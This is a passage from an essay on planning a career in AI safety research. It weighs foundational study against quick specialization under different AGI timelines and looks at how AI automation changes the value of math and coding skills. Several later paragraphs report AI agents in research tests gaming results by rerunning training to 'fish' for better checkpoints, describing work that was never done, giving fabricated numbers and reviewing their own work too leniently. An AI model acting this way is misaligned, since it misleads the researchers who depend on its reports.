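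Job postings are less informative about math. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analyzed AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. The board labeled 43% of them as needing research skills and 21% as needing software engineering, and almost half of the software engineering jobs also called for research. At the leading AI companies, information security was the most common label, at 49%. The board had no label for mathematics and labeled only the most important skills for each job, so the figures can't show how much math the work required.

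Anyone who has planned backward from a job in technical research may be poorly suited to the positions employers find hardest to fill. Leaders in the 2025 survey had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. The organizers of a 2026 training program for generalists say that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings may attract hundreds of applicants but rarely more than five who are qualified, and sometimes none. The organizers have an interest in saying this, but the survey results are consistent with their claim. This is some evidence for Ngo's old worry about training people for current shortages, though studying more mathematics would not prepare people for these jobs either.

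There are also few junior jobs in direct work. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026, and classed only 6% as accessible to people early in their careers. The count included only publicly advertised roles and excluded the largest AI companies. Most beginners who follow the advice to start early will probably have to do so through their own projects, a professor's research group or a fellowship.

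## How limited time and AI's own skills change the calculation

Graham's advice assumes that people will have time to use their options. Many people entering AI safety doubt they will, because they expect AI to transform the world, or take over their own work, within a few years. For them, the calculation depends on their horizon, which is the number of years, counted from the start of training, in which they expect their work to matter.

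### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the horizon matters. Suppose a generalist spends two years on foundations, which leaves T − 2 years of work if the horizon is T years. A specialist trains for three months in one kind of research and then starts work. The specialist has a 50% chance of having to switch to another kind later, which would take a year, while the generalist can switch without losing time. On average, the specialist loses 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 years and works for T − 0.75 years.

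If both produced the same amount per year, the specialist would produce more in total. To overtake the specialist, the generalist has to produce more than (T − 0.75) ÷ (T − 2) times as much per year. The table gives this factor for three horizons, first under the original assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | T = 20 | T = 5 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 1.07 | 1.42 | 2.25 |
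| The generalist also needs the three months of special training | 1.08 | 1.55 | 3.00 |
| A switch costs three months instead of a year | 1.09 | 1.54 | 2.63 |
| Foundations take one year instead of two | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| The specialist is certain to switch, at a cost of two years | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

A figure below 1 means that studying foundations is the better choice even if it adds nothing to yearly output. This happens when the chance of a switch multiplied by the time it takes exceeds 1.75 years. At even odds, a switch would have to take more than three and a half years. Switches between empirical specialties probably take far less time, judging by Ziegler's six weeks. A programmer who had to learn the mathematics for alignment theory might need closer to three and a half years.

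The length of the preparation matters as much as its content. A generalist who spent six months on foundations and then three months on special training would lose 0.75 years, the same as the specialist. Any gain would then put the generalist ahead. Wentworth's full list took him five or six years, which would use up a five-year horizon.

The size of the gain is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* does a similar calculation for a five-year horizon, in which a year of training is worthwhile if it makes someone 30% more productive for the other four. As evidence that such gains are possible, it notes that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates. But it also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30% and each earlier year by only about 6%. Caplan thinks much of the benefit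 comes from having the degree. If earnings tracked output, two years of study without a diploma would add about 12%, which in the first row's example would be worthwhile only with a horizon of more than about twelve years. However, earnings are a poor measure of research output, and studying well-chosen foundations may raise it more than the average college course does.

The model also leaves out learning on the job. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, people replying to a student pointed out that someone working at a safety organization also gains skills, and that these fit the problems better. They added that a doctoral student can contribute before finishing the degree. The first point favors the specialist, and the second favors anyone whose training includes research. The model also assumes that the specialist finds work immediately, which is optimistic when so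 few junior jobs exist.

### How much time forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most mental work as well as people. They also define AGI differently, so their dates are not directly comparable.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Its main evidence is a report by the evaluation group METR on how far AI has automated research at Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). A student who began two years of foundations in January 2027 would have little or no time to use them if these forecasts were right and AGI made the student's work unnecessary.

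In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while fellow researcher Ege Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If the student's horizon extended to that year, it would be 13 years long, and foundations would have to raise yearly output by only 11%.

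A panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave a much later median date of 2050 in a survey from April and May 2026, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The survey defined AGI demandingly, as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person.

There is some reason to discount the panel's date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months of forecasts are limited evidence about a threshold that may be decades away.

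In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society transforms will depend more on human and organizational change than on capabilities. If they are right, a researcher's work could still matter years after AI meets some definition of AGI. It could also stop mattering before AGI, if AI learns to do that researcher's job first.

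### What career advisers conclude

Jurkovic's advice is the most urgent. He wants most people without technical backgrounds, and plausibly many with them, to choose work that could produce results in the next 6 to 12 months, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development. For technical people outside AI companies, he favors measuring AI progress and investigating incidents. He still wants some people to work on alignment in case superintelligence comes soon. Very few of these options would give a beginner time to study for two years first.

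虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a June 2026 talk to young researchers by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic. He said that the usual path from a PhD through a postdoctoral job to tenure is no longer safe if AGI comes within three years, and that a single prompt to a new model might soon outdo two years of a researcher's work. He advised choosing research that benefits as computing power grows. Specialists also face a risk here because the methods they train in can become obsolete, and the model above includes that risk only as a possible switch.

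A PhD is the clearest test of this advice because it is the longest common form of training. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says a PhD takes three to seven years and recommends direct work to people who mainly want to build skills or credibility. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit usually matters more than forecasts, and warns against paying too much attention to a median date. But it also says that a PhD purely to build skills looks worse if time is very short, and that people should first check whether they can enter the field without one.

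The warning about medians matters in the worked example. Someone who gives equal odds to a three-year and a twenty-year horizon should average the two cases. The specialist can then expect 10.75 years of work and the generalist 9.5, so foundations have to raise the generalist's yearly output by only 13% to match the specialist's total. The twenty-year case has the larger effect on the average because it contains most of the years.

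That average treats every year of work as equally valuable. If a year in the short scenario were worth five times as much, perhaps because major decisions were coming soon and few people were working on them, the required gain would rise to 33%. So people who agree about the dates can still disagree about how long to train.

80,000 Hours makes a separate case for preparing even if time is short. It expects the most important moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, so it says people should try to be in the best position to help by then. This argument is stronger for policy than for alignment research, where 80,000 Hours says the total amount done before AGI matters most. On its page for a podcast episode recorded in May 2026, it also advises people to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks, because a new graduate and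 a senior official have very different leverage. The graduate gives up less than the official by spending a year on training.

Current advice to newcomers mostly favors starting. Madeleine L (2026), in *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, collected suggestions at a conference in September 2026 and summed them up in one person's words: "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reason given was that newcomers need to revise their views quickly, and other people help with that.

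### Whether math and coding are still upwind

AI now does much of the work that made math and programming valuable. 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, some with proofs that the program Lean can check. In November, *REE* (Xuan, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 research problems from 23 domains. Each problem came with a working solution to improve and a numerical score. The best two agents beat the established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of the problems. On average, they passed the experts within two hours, mostly by adapting or combining known methods.

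Results like these change how much the transfer asymmetry matters, though they don't reverse it. Mathematicians once had to learn to program before running experiments, but AI can now write much of that code, which makes math a better starting point for empirical research. However, if AI also makes other switches faster, a specialist loses less by choosing the wrong field. Over five years in the example, shortening a switch to three months raises the gain that foundations must provide from 42% to 54%. AI tutors could have the opposite effect by shortening the time needed to learn foundations. If they halved the two years, the required gain would fall from 42% to 6%.

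Gabe M, whose 2024 post recommended taking a class or two and then doing many projects, predicted that machine learning engineering skills would matter less as AI got better at writing code, but that knowing deep learning fundamentals would still help people decide which experiments to run. Gabe M gave the example of a friend who hadn't studied computer science but had good ideas about AI risk. The friend got into the MATS fellowship in 2023, had GPT-4 write most of the code for the experiments, and did very well.

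Events since then mostly support the prediction. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton asked a system built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate the questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each, the system had six days and $3,000 in computing credits. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article by Nature Portfolio, reports that it ran hundreds of experiments in days without getting stuck on errors, and caught some of its own fabrications. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored its work 2 and 1 out of 6. It had settled on hypotheses too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own work too leniently. Some experts thought that tighter controls around the model would fix part of this.

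The engineering half of the prediction needs a qualification. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialized AI chip time. The better result reached 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not fully match it, so carrying out an idea remained difficult too. Employers also still test coding in interviews, regardless of what AI can do on the job.

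The half about fundamentals has only indirect support, because these tests measured agents working alone. They didn't compare how well people with and without deep learning knowledge direct the same AI.

### Performing a skill and judging the results

AI can have different effects on the value of performing a skill and the value of judging its results. If AI can write an experiment's code in minutes, being able to write it by hand is worth less, but being able to tell whether the experiment answers the question may be worth more because there are more experiments to judge.

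In one example from Owen and Bye, both models were struggling to make progress and repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. One described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. This works because, if a method does nothing and scores vary around the baseline in a bell curve, the best of ten independent runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the baseline. Even if the code works well, a researcher who doesn't know this may accept the improvement without asking how many runs there were.

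Checking often takes knowledge of the subject as well. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine AI agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at American national laboratories set the conditions the follow-ups had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

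Agents succeeded in Xuan's tests, but those problems came with a score to improve, and these did not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents. Kapoor also worked on the Princeton test, so their claim and that test are not independent evidence.

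Once Lean has verified a mathematical proof, nobody has to search it for mistakes. Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement captures the intended idea and whether the theorem is relevant to a real AI system. Both decisions require mathematical understanding, though a theorist probably needs less practice in long calculations than before.

But people usually learn to judge work by doing it themselves. Osmani (2026) writes in *The Agent-Era Career* that he built his judgment by fixing bugs and writing routine code, which agents now do. He expects judgment to fade without practice, and advises engineers to solve a few important problems without an agent and learn at least one system from end to end. He argues from his own career and gives no measurements. Sohl-Dickstein takes a similar position on writing. He uses AI for code, charts and finding flaws, but won't let it write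 his first drafts because he thinks that would hand over the thinking too.

If they are right, a newcomer still has to prove some theorems and write some programs by hand, even though AI could do it faster. Nobody has established how much of this practice is enough, or how long human judgment will stay ahead. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and plan to repeat their test, and Todd's scorecard is a reason not to assume that AI's current weaknesses will last. This uncertainty matters much more to a student planning for twenty years than to one planning for three, because the advantage has to last longer.
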